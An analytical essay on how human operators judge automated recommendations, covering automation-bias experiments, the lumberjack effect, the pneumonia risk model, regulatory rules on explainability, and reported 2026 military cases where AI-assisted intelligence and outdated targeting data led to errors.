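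The software recommended the wrong vehicle in 17.5% of missions because it missed a factor or miscalculated its effect. On some other missions it made smaller mistakes but still recommended the right vehicle, so participants couldn't simply reject the recommendation whenever they spotted a wrong number. After each choice, the two groups with graphs had three seconds to say whether the software's information was accurate.

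Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89% and cut the average time for correct decisions from 17.4 seconds to 16.1. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, so participants with recommendations did better than both the software alone and their own performance without its advice. This is better than the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people working with AI, but the conditions were favorable. The map showed everything participants needed to check the software, and they could work out the answer in less than 20 seconds. After every mission, the experimenters also told them whether they and the software had been right. Controllers seldom get such feedback when they reject a suggested turn, because they don't see what the turn would have done.

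With recommendations, participants who had the extra information chose correctly in 91% of missions, significantly more often than those who lacked it. The extra information made no significant difference without recommendations, when those who had it chose correctly in 86% of missions. The researchers had predicted the reverse. A direct test of whether the benefit differed between the two conditions was not significant (*p* = 0.28), so the results don't quite establish the researchers' conclusion that the information improved choices only when advice came with it. The safer conclusion is that the experiment did not support the idea that information works better without advice.

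It did find a small sign that recommendations reduce scrutiny. Participants judged correctly whether the software's information was accurate in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) but amounts to less than one mission in a block of 60. Participants without recommendations also reported a higher workload when they had extra information to read than when they didn't, which Gegoff and colleagues take as another sign that these participants were studying it more closely.

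To find out how well people separated good recommendations from bad ones, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(share of right recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often has a *d*′ of zero. In the experiment, *d*′ ranged from 1.97 to 2.53 and was higher with the extra information. An operator who leans toward neither acceptance nor rejection would correctly accept or reject about 84% of recommendations at a *d*′ of 1.97 and 90% at 2.53.

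However, the extra information also made participants more inclined to agree with the software. At a *d*′ of 2.53, an operator who accepts 95% of the right recommendations will still accept about 19% of the wrong ones. Operators can therefore get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones while also becoming more inclined to accept both, and the overall score will not show the second change. If wrong recommendations are dangerous, the designer needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations.

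Unexpectedly, correct decisions took longest with the middle level of detail. They took 19.9 seconds with the plain bars, compared with 14.2 with the basic display and 15.7 with the bars and arithmetic. Participants who saw the arithmetic also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system than those who saw only the bars, though their average trust rating was only 2.57 out of 5. With the plain bars, people probably had to redo the calculation before they could check it, whereas with the arithmetic they could compare the software's working with the map.

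Students who learned the task that morning differ from professionals in skill and motivation, and real vehicle control is more complicated. The experiment also didn't measure situation awareness itself. The 89% shows how well people decided with the recommendation in front of them, so it doesn't tell us how well a controller would decide without one just after the software failed.

### The lumberjack effect

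A tool that stops working leaves operators to resume the job by hand. Researchers who study this moment often invoke the "lumberjack effect", from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The idea is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lightens workload while the automation works, but makes the loss of performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that Linda Onnasch led. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

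Many of the original studies did not report how large their effects were, so the analysts worked with rankings. Within each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, giving tied ranks where a difference was not significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. With three conditions there are three pairs. If the more automated condition does better in all three, tau is +1. If it does better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it does worse in all three, tau is −1.

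Across 16 studies, the average tau for routine performance was +0.51. Across nine studies, it was −0.34 for performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to take over by hand. Workload tended to fall as automation rose, but the results varied widely between studies. The average for situation awareness was −0.29. Five studies pointed to a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

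These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, not by how much. The awareness figure also combines different kinds of measures. Some studies used factual questions, some used self-ratings, and some inferred poor awareness when people followed wrong advice. The last method is partly circular, because people can follow wrong advice for reasons other than poor awareness.

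The most influential finding came from six studies that compared tools that analyze information with tools that select an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action oneself helps keep the situation in mind, much as people remember words they produced better than words they read. On this view, designers who worry about breakdowns should keep people involved in choosing actions, even if software does most of the analysis. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks.

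There is less evidence for the boundary than the figure of −0.90 suggests. The analysts looked for it only after seeing the main results. Judging by the study-by-study results, the breakdown figure comes from just two of the six studies, which share authors with each other and with the meta-analysis. The other four include the three comparisons of status and recommendations described above, on aircraft identification, icing and targeting. Those three tested wrong advice and did not have people take over from a failed system. They support the same boundary in a different way, but they are already in the meta-analysis, so treating them as separate evidence would count them twice.

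### The nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 studies were students doing simplified tasks. Only three studies used experts, and in one of them, a study of air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no effect on any measure. The analysts found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three studies are too few to rule out an effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had agreed that research should move away from "constrained artificial situations" toward the problems designers face in real operating environments. In the 2020 experiment, licensed crews used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant, to test the system that relieves excess pressure. They used a computerized procedure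 system that helped them through the steps, and worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation.

Contrary to expectations, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, operators did not get worse at handling failures, and workload did not change as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack model to complex work.

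In their reply, Wickens and colleagues first object that the experiment tested a failure in the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid. A valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working, and a more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew handle a stuck valve. This objection is decisive on the narrow question of whether the study tests the lumberjack effect. The study still has practical value because it shows that crews with a working aid could deal with trouble in the plant, but it can't show what they would have done if the aid had skipped a step or gone blank.

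The second objection concerns the awareness measure, in which operators said how important various plant readings were at a given point. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' higher scores may therefore reflect a better sense of priorities, or general knowledge of the plant.

Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. With eight crews in each order of conditions, it may have been too small to detect a real decline in how well crews handled failures. The small sample is a fair reason to doubt the null results, but a weaker reason to doubt the awareness finding, where the researchers did detect an effect, in the opposite direction.

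The last dispute is over the operators' own reports. When asked, operators reported more signs of being out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not declined, and Wickens and colleagues accuse them of discounting inconvenient data. Jamieson and Skraaning had some reason to be cautious about self-ratings, but an experienced crew's unease may also be the first sign of a problem that would affect performance only when the aid failed.

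The two sets of results may differ because plant crews already know what action to expect, a possibility that neither side stresses. In a routine plant test, the procedure's writers have already chosen the actions, so software that guides a crew through the steps, or carries some of them out, may take away very little decision-making. The crew can also check the software against what the procedure should do next. In a targeting or icing task, the recommendation replaces a choice that the operator would have had to make from scratch. If that explains the difference, expertise and realism matter less than whether the operator has an independent expectation of the right action.

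Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and that the effect's relevance to such work is still open. To settle this, researchers would have to have the procedure system itself fail while a licensed crew was using it, going blank in some runs and calling for a wrong step in others. They would also need to ask the crew factual questions about the plant just before each failure, such as which valves were open and whether the pressure was rising or falling.

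## The basis of an output: data, inference, assumptions and track record

The basis of an output includes the data and their sources, the inference the software drew from them, the assumptions behind that inference, and the tool's record in similar cases. A nuclear crew running a routine test may be able to judge a computer's suggestion without knowing any of this, because they already know which step should come next. An operator who doesn't know what to expect has to examine the basis to judge the output.

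Suppose software forecasts that two airliners will pass three miles apart in eight minutes. The data are radar positions and the routes in the flight plans. The inference is a calculation that extends both flight paths forward. The software assumes that both aircraft will keep to those routes and stay level. The track record is how often earlier forecasts of this kind, made eight minutes ahead, were right.

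A forecast can be accurate and still have a poor basis. If the software uses an old route for one aircraft and an old wind speed for another, the two errors may cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so again. A confidence figure doesn't show that the basis is sound, because software that displays "95% likely" may have calculated that figure from the same old route.

An explanation is an account of why the tool produced a particular output. It may describe the basis well, or it may be incomplete or wrong. A display can also show part of the basis, such as the time of the last radar update, without explaining the output.

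### What a display can show

A display can give the source and time of each data item that matters to the output. Next to the conflict warning, it might show "positions: radar, 6 seconds ago; westbound route: flight plan, last changed 09:10". A controller who cleared the westbound flight onto a new route by radio a minute ago would see why the warning is wrong. The display should also show which inputs are missing, because software often fills gaps with default values that look like measurements.

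The display can separate observations from the software's inferences. Many maps could do this with a solid line for the path an aircraft has flown and a dashed line for the path ahead. The boundary is not sharp, since even a radar position has gone through some processing. A workable test for an observation is whether the operator could confirm it without the tool. Showing the steps behind an inference can also help. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants reached correct decisions faster when they saw the software's arithmetic than when they saw only its totals.

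Assumptions are harder to display because there are so many of them. Conflict-detection software assumes that the radar works and that aircraft don't stop in midair, but controllers don't need to see those assumptions on the display. The assumptions worth showing are those that would change the output if they were false and that the operator might know are false. "Assumes westbound flight stays at 35,000 feet" is useful to a controller who has just heard that flight's pilot ask to climb. But developers can only list the assumptions they know they have made.

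A single accuracy figure is nearly useless as a track record when the event is rare. If one pair of aircraft in a hundred would come too close, software that never gives a warning is right 99% of the time. The controller needs to know what share of the warnings were correct and what share of the real conflicts the software missed, preferably in traffic like today's.

Those figures are hard to collect in a working control room. Once the controller turns one of the aircraft, nobody finds out whether the two would have come too close, so a correct warning that someone acted on looks the same afterward as a false alarm. Developers can replay recorded traffic in a simulator without the turn to see what would have happened. Developers of medical systems can't replay a patient's illness without the treatment.

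### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes why the project's most accurate models were never used on patients.

Those models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The project also tested a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

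The rule was true of the patients in the data. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

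Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same treatment as those in the training data. Learning that asthma lowers risk therefore made a model more accurate on those tests.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based system had, but nobody found it in the networks themselves. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but gives each factor a weight that a person can read and change.

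Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a kind of model that people can inspect more fully. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. The model adds up points for each fact about a patient:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the patient's probability of death and *β*₀ is a starting value that reflects the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one fact, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ gives the points for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. An average risk of 10% corresponds to a starting value of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. If everything else about the patient is average, one point raises the total to about −1.2 and the risk to about 23%.

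Each term is a separate graph, so a doctor can examine them one by one. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape, and 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

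The model scored 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846), which are harder to inspect, and logistic regression (0.843). Using a model that people can inspect therefore did not reduce accuracy in this case. But all the methods scored about the same on this dataset, and the newer model's pneumonia results don't include the dataset on which the neural networks had been far ahead.

The data on who lived and died were real, the inference was statistically sound, and the track record on past patients was good. The fault was an unstated assumption that a new patient would get the same care as earlier patients with the same history. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the original model as correct for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen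 under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient is choosing the care, so the forecast assumes what the doctor has yet to decide.

A useful display would therefore have shown that asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk, and that the outcomes in the data reflected the treatment earlier patients had received. The first fact alone would probably have made a doctor suspicious, because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. But doctors could easily have missed a false pattern that agreed with medical intuition. They would also have had to rely on their own knowledge to correct the model, because the records contained little about how asthma patients fare without intensive care.

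### The report on a Chinese ship

In the pneumonia project, researchers had the data and could find out how the prediction came about. People who read a finished report may not be able to. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such a case, relying on unnamed sources. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran that spring, a Chinese vessel in the region was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

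According to CNN's sources, as summarized by the Israeli news site Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered only then that it had been prepared with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

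One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had almost started a war. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials eventually found the mistake. The account is secondhand and incomplete, and the lessons below hold only if the sources are right.

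If they are, the report's readers lost sight of its basis in two steps. First, the chatbot merged the sources, which made it hard to tell which statements came from the manifest, which from an intercept and which from the chatbot's own guess about what the material was. The analyst could in principle have gone back to the originals, but the report's standard format then hid the guess from everyone else. Military decision-makers usually trust reports in this format, presumably because they expect that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Here AI produced a report that looked the same, although no analyst had done that work.

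Officials learned of the chatbot's role only after examining the report more closely, so it can't have been obvious to someone reading in a hurry. However, CNN's sources don't appear to have said outright that readers couldn't see where the claim came from.

Suppose the report had presented its central claim in four lines instead of one. (The lines here are invented because the actual report is not public.) The first line gives the item's name as it appears in the manifest, with the date and source. The second identifies the item as a nuclear component and labels this as a chatbot's inference that no specialist has checked. The third notes the assumption that the manifest's wording refers to that component and not to something more ordinary. The fourth gives the chatbot's error rate in identifying cargo, or notes that nobody has measured it. A commander reading these lines would know to call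 a specialist before sending aircraft.

A general label such as "prepared with AI assistance" would be much less useful. If most reports carry it, readers will learn to ignore it, and they can't tell from it whether a chatbot corrected the spelling or identified the cargo.

Analysts made similar mistakes before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief colleagues on where their data came from and how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the data's origin. The lack of common rules adds to the problem. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that, according to officials and experts in CNN's story, parts of the US government use different tools under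 different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

### What regulators require

Civilian regulators have tried to define what a user must be able to understand, and American law on medical software comes closest to the notion of basis. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that the software is intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them. Software that fails this condition is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

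FDA interprets the condition in its final, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The consultancy Innolitics provides a full transcript in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and their required quality, describe the method in plain language, and describe the data behind it well enough for doctors to compare them with their own patients. It also recommends that developers report validation results and identify groups of patients for whom the software is untested or performs unevenly. For each patient, the software should show which inputs are missing or corrupted.

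In two of FDA's examples, software ranks approved drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for results in similar patients. The software that ranks chemotherapy drugs meets the condition because the doctor can open the full studies and see which of them most closely match the patient. The software that ranks depression treatments fails because the doctor can't do either. In a third example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails, even though developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor can't tell which information from the patient's record the software used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors led to the suggestion.

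The pneumonia model shows a gap in these recommendations. A developer could accurately describe the patients the model was trained on, and make them look representative, without mentioning that many of them had gone to intensive care. But if the developer also displayed the factors that influenced each prediction, as FDA's mammogram example implies it should, the doctor would see that asthma had lowered the predicted risk.

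FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. For example, an estimate of a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can qualify for lighter regulatory treatment, but not if it covers the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is always a device. FDA's position is realistic about human limits, but it leaves open how to show the basis to someone who has only a minute, like the air traffic controller.

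The current version dates from January 2026. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift. The text supports this reading, since it still requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The main change, which National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) also describes, is that FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That makes the basis more important, because a doctor who sees a single option is not reminded that there might be others.

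The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, whereas the American rule determines which software is left unregulated. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers, the organizations using a system, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions they receive must cover the system's accuracy and known limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

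In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties. Starting December 2, 2027, they will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as managing electricity supplies. Starting August 2, 2028, they will also apply to AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

"Interpret" is a weaker requirement than "review the basis". A controller can correctly interpret "three miles in eight minutes" as a forecast of the distance between two aircraft without knowing which route the software used. The Act requires providers to supply information that helps explain an output, but only where applicable. Its provisions are strongest on the track record and the operator's power to refuse, and weaker on the data and inference behind a particular output.

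Air traffic software falls mainly under aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written its own guidance for machine learning. EASA defines explainability as giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the application produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and at the right time. It uses the term "operational explainability" for what people need when they use a system in service, as opposed to what its developers or accident investigators need.

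EASA expects designers to fit the information to the time available, which suits controllers and pilots better than FDA's approach. EASA's focus on how a result comes about also covers the inference well, but it would help less with the asthma problem. A system could explain perfectly how it arrived at a low risk and still leave out the care that earlier patients had received.

None of these rules would have applied to the report on the Chinese ship. The FDA covers medicine, EASA covers civil aviation, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

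### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a medical AI system with a well-tested record can deserve trust even if nobody understands how it works. He said that medicine seldom has the causal knowledge people often expect of experts, such as an engineer's understanding of why a bridge will carry a load. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't certain how lithium stabilizes mood. Their judgments about individual patients are often just as opaque.

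London also pointed out that a convincing explanation can be dangerous. For a long time, surgeons treating breast cancer removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his conclusion that careful testing of whether an intervention works is the most important task, and that patients suffer when the demand for explanations comes first. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will get worse care.

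*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View". Some of its critics deny that hospitals have to choose. Cynthia Rudin argues that an interpretable system could in principle replace any opaque one, and the later pneumonia results are at least one example. London answered that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

A more basic objection is that a track record describes a group, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of patients overall. It is right for about 98% of the nine in ten who are typical, but for only 68% of the rest, who have unusual combinations of illnesses. A doctor who knows only the average will trust the tool far too much with an unusual patient.

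Developers can report results for narrower groups, as FDA recommends, but these groups soon have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. If the tool was right about eight of the ten earlier patients who closely resembled this one, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to more than 90%. When there are so few similar cases, the doctor has to look at what the tool did with this patient's data.

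In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend that kind of check. They note that clinical trials often have unrepresentative participants and go out of date quickly. In health records, unlike in images, a single input has a clear meaning, so a doctor may see that the tool treated a laboratory result as harmless, find the same result worrying, and decide not to trust the prediction for that patient. They accept that explanations of a model can't replace testing and are not evidence about what causes a disease, but they think medicine needs both explanations and testing.

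They also question the comparison with drugs. Anyone can take an aspirin, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to recognize when it is going wrong. An AI tool is more like the X-ray machine if its user is supposed to catch its mistakes.

The pneumonia project complicates both positions. The neural networks had an excellent record of predicting deaths, but that record didn't cover the decisions a hospital would have based on the predictions. Meeting London's higher standard, evidence that an intervention works in practice, would have required a clinical trial in which the networks helped decide who went home. Some asthma patients might have died before the trial revealed the problem. The researchers avoided this because they could read the rules of a different, less accurate system. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that inspecting models can rule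 out bad ones before a trial begins.

Seeing the tool's reasons won't necessarily help doctors make better decisions. They may start rejecting good predictions because the reasons look strange to them, and overriding a tool with a strong record can do more harm than good.

How much of the basis an operator needs therefore depends on the operator's job. A good track record may be enough if the tool does the same task many times a day, in conditions like those of its tests, and other safeguards can catch its errors. An operator who is the safeguard needs more than the record. A controller may know that ten of every hundred suggested turns are bad, but must check the positions, the route and the assumptions behind a particular turn to find out whether it is one of them.

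## Whether an output fits the situation at hand

An output is relevant if it fits the present case. That depends on how current its data are, whether developers validated the tool for such conditions, and whether the output addresses the operator's question and goals. A controller can find nothing wrong with the radar positions, route and assumptions behind a suggested turn and still have good reason to refuse it because it does not fit the situation.

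An output may not fit the current situation because its data is out of date. Suppose a hospital's dosing software recommends potassium because a blood test at six in the morning showed a low level. A nurse gave the patient potassium at eight, and nobody has repeated the test. The recommendation was right at six, but following it at nine could be dangerous because the patient has already had a dose.

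The situation may fall outside the conditions the developers tested. For example, software that forecasts temperatures in a chemical plant might have an excellent record when the plant runs at 60 to 100% of full output. During a restart at 20%, that record is poor evidence that the forecast will be accurate, even though the readings are current and accurate.

The output may not account for something the operator knows. For example, conflict software might recommend a turn to the north when the controller has just heard by telephone that the military will close the airspace there in ten minutes.

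An output may also serve a different goal from the operator's. Suppose software accurately ranks patients by their risk of returning to hospital within a month. A nurse with time for one home visit wants to know which patient a visit would keep out of hospital. The patient at the top of the list may be so ill that a visit would make no difference. The pneumonia model had a similar flaw as a guide to treatment.

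These failures overlap, since the nurse who gave the potassium also has information the software lacks. The distinction is still useful because it shows who can catch the mistake. A doctor who has never met the patient can spot an old blood test from its time stamp, but if nobody has entered an airspace closure, the display can't show it and the controller has to catch the mistake.

### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

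An operator may have information that the software lacks and still not use it. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, on a computer planner for rerouting flights around bad weather. One screen mapped the routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other showed each route's turbulence, fuel use and arrival time.

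Ten pilots used each of three versions. With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the software filled in the altitudes, fuel and times. The constraints version also let the pilot set a destination and the maximum turbulence and precipitation, then found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both functions and also opened each case with a suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

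The software searched for a route as if the forecast were certain. It could not represent the chance that a storm would grow or drift, so it accepted a path that passed just clear of a storm's forecast position.

For one flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this produced a poor suggestion. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile, and these two could have merged, so a western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the constraints version and one of the ten who sketched their own routes.

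The counts differ in the expected direction, but the groups are small and the researchers report no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a *p* of about 0.30 for one in ten versus four in ten, so chance could easily explain the difference.

An earlier case, a flight from Portland toward Chicago with a line of thunderstorms in the way, provides firmer evidence. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its path close to the storms. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six stayed farther away (*p* < 0.004 across the three groups). All these routes were reasonable, but the sketchers who stayed farther away talked about what would happen if the storms moved farther north, which suggests that they were thinking about the forecast's uncertainty.

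Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Pilots who sketched their own route had to build it one leg at a time. At one waypoint they zoomed in to decide whether to continue past the storm or turn toward the destination, and they could see that the turn passed close to the storm. Pilots who received a finished route usually looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

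Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on both sides of the weather in that case, more than in either of the other groups. But several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence in its last third, then accepted the computer's suggestion, the eastern route, without examining it as critically. One of them said afterward that he would prefer the western route.

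Working without suggestions also had drawbacks. In another case, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three sketchers never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with computer suggestions, 19 chose the more efficient northern side. On the Texas flight, one sketcher went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The sketcher who flew between the two storms had found that route himself.

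Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, present data from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. They conclude that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can affect how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. This makes the operator a weaker safeguard, because the user has to account for uncertainty when the planning software ignores it. However, the participants who sketched their own routes never received a suggestion, so their results don't show whether asking for the operator's view first and giving advice afterward would work.

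The pilots also disagreed about goals. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the route north of an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly north. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. The version of the planner made no clear difference to their choices, and Layton and colleagues see no objective way to decide which pilots were right. A planner that looks for the shortest route favors saving fuel over staying farther from the storm, and a pilot who prefers more distance needs to know that.

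### Context or explanation

Operators need to know the situation to judge whether advice fits it, so a display could describe the situation instead of explaining how the software reached its answer. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared the two approaches with 180 online participants, who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars.

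In each of ten trials, participants studied six charts of a probe's planned descent, such as one showing its speed at each altitude, and decided whether to land it or abort. They then saw the AI's verdict and made a final decision. The verdicts were scripted, and were right 60% of the time and wrong in particular weather conditions. Participants had to notice this pattern for themselves.

One group saw only the charts and the verdict. A second group first saw three screens of context on navigation signals, the atmosphere and the expected entry angle. They judged whether conditions were risky and learned how the AI had judged them. A third group received a one-sentence explanation with each verdict. The explanation always supported the verdict, even when the verdict was wrong and the charts used to justify it were ambiguous or contradicted it. A fourth group received both the context and the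 explanation.

Participants with no aid made the right final decision about 70% of the time, and those with any of the aids about 80%. The differences between the aids were not significant. Accepting every AI verdict would have been right 60% of the time, so all the groups did better than the AI alone. But even with an aid, participants agreed with roughly two in five of the AI's wrong verdicts.

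Participants who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often than those who had context. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks, because the published analysis tests whether any of the four groups differ, not whether these two do. Its *F* statistic of 3.47 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.02, although the paper's table gives a value far below 0.0001. The data for the no-aid and context groups also came from the team's earlier experiments, so differences between the samples may have contributed.

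Srivastava and Feigh also conclude that context helped people identify the conditions in which the AI erred, but their results section gives no figure for this. The design also favored that outcome. The AI failed in certain weather, and only the context screens showed the weather, so participants who had only the explanation could hardly have identified it as the cause. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that context is better than explanation in general. It illustrates the narrower point that an explanation that omits the condition on which a tool's reliability depends can't help people recognize when the tool is unreliable.

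### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total at over 170 people, most of them children, and Press TV's *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026), from Iranian state media, puts it at 168. AFP could not reach the site in the first days to verify Iran's figures, according to Prothom Alo's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026).

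The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The New Indian Express summarizes what officials familiar with it told Bloomberg, and The Decoder summarizes a report in the Los Angeles Times. The two accounts largely agree, but they may come from the same reporting, since The Decoder also mentions a Defense Intelligence Agency response to Bloomberg.

By these accounts, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images going back almost a decade showed that walls and separate entrances had come to divide the school from the military area, and that there was a playground. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual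 entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Decoder adds, citing the New York Times, that the imagery used was seven years old.

The entry then went into planning for an opening assault that reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Those comparisons help a planner decide how to attack a target, but they don't show whether the site is still a military one. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to a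 Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

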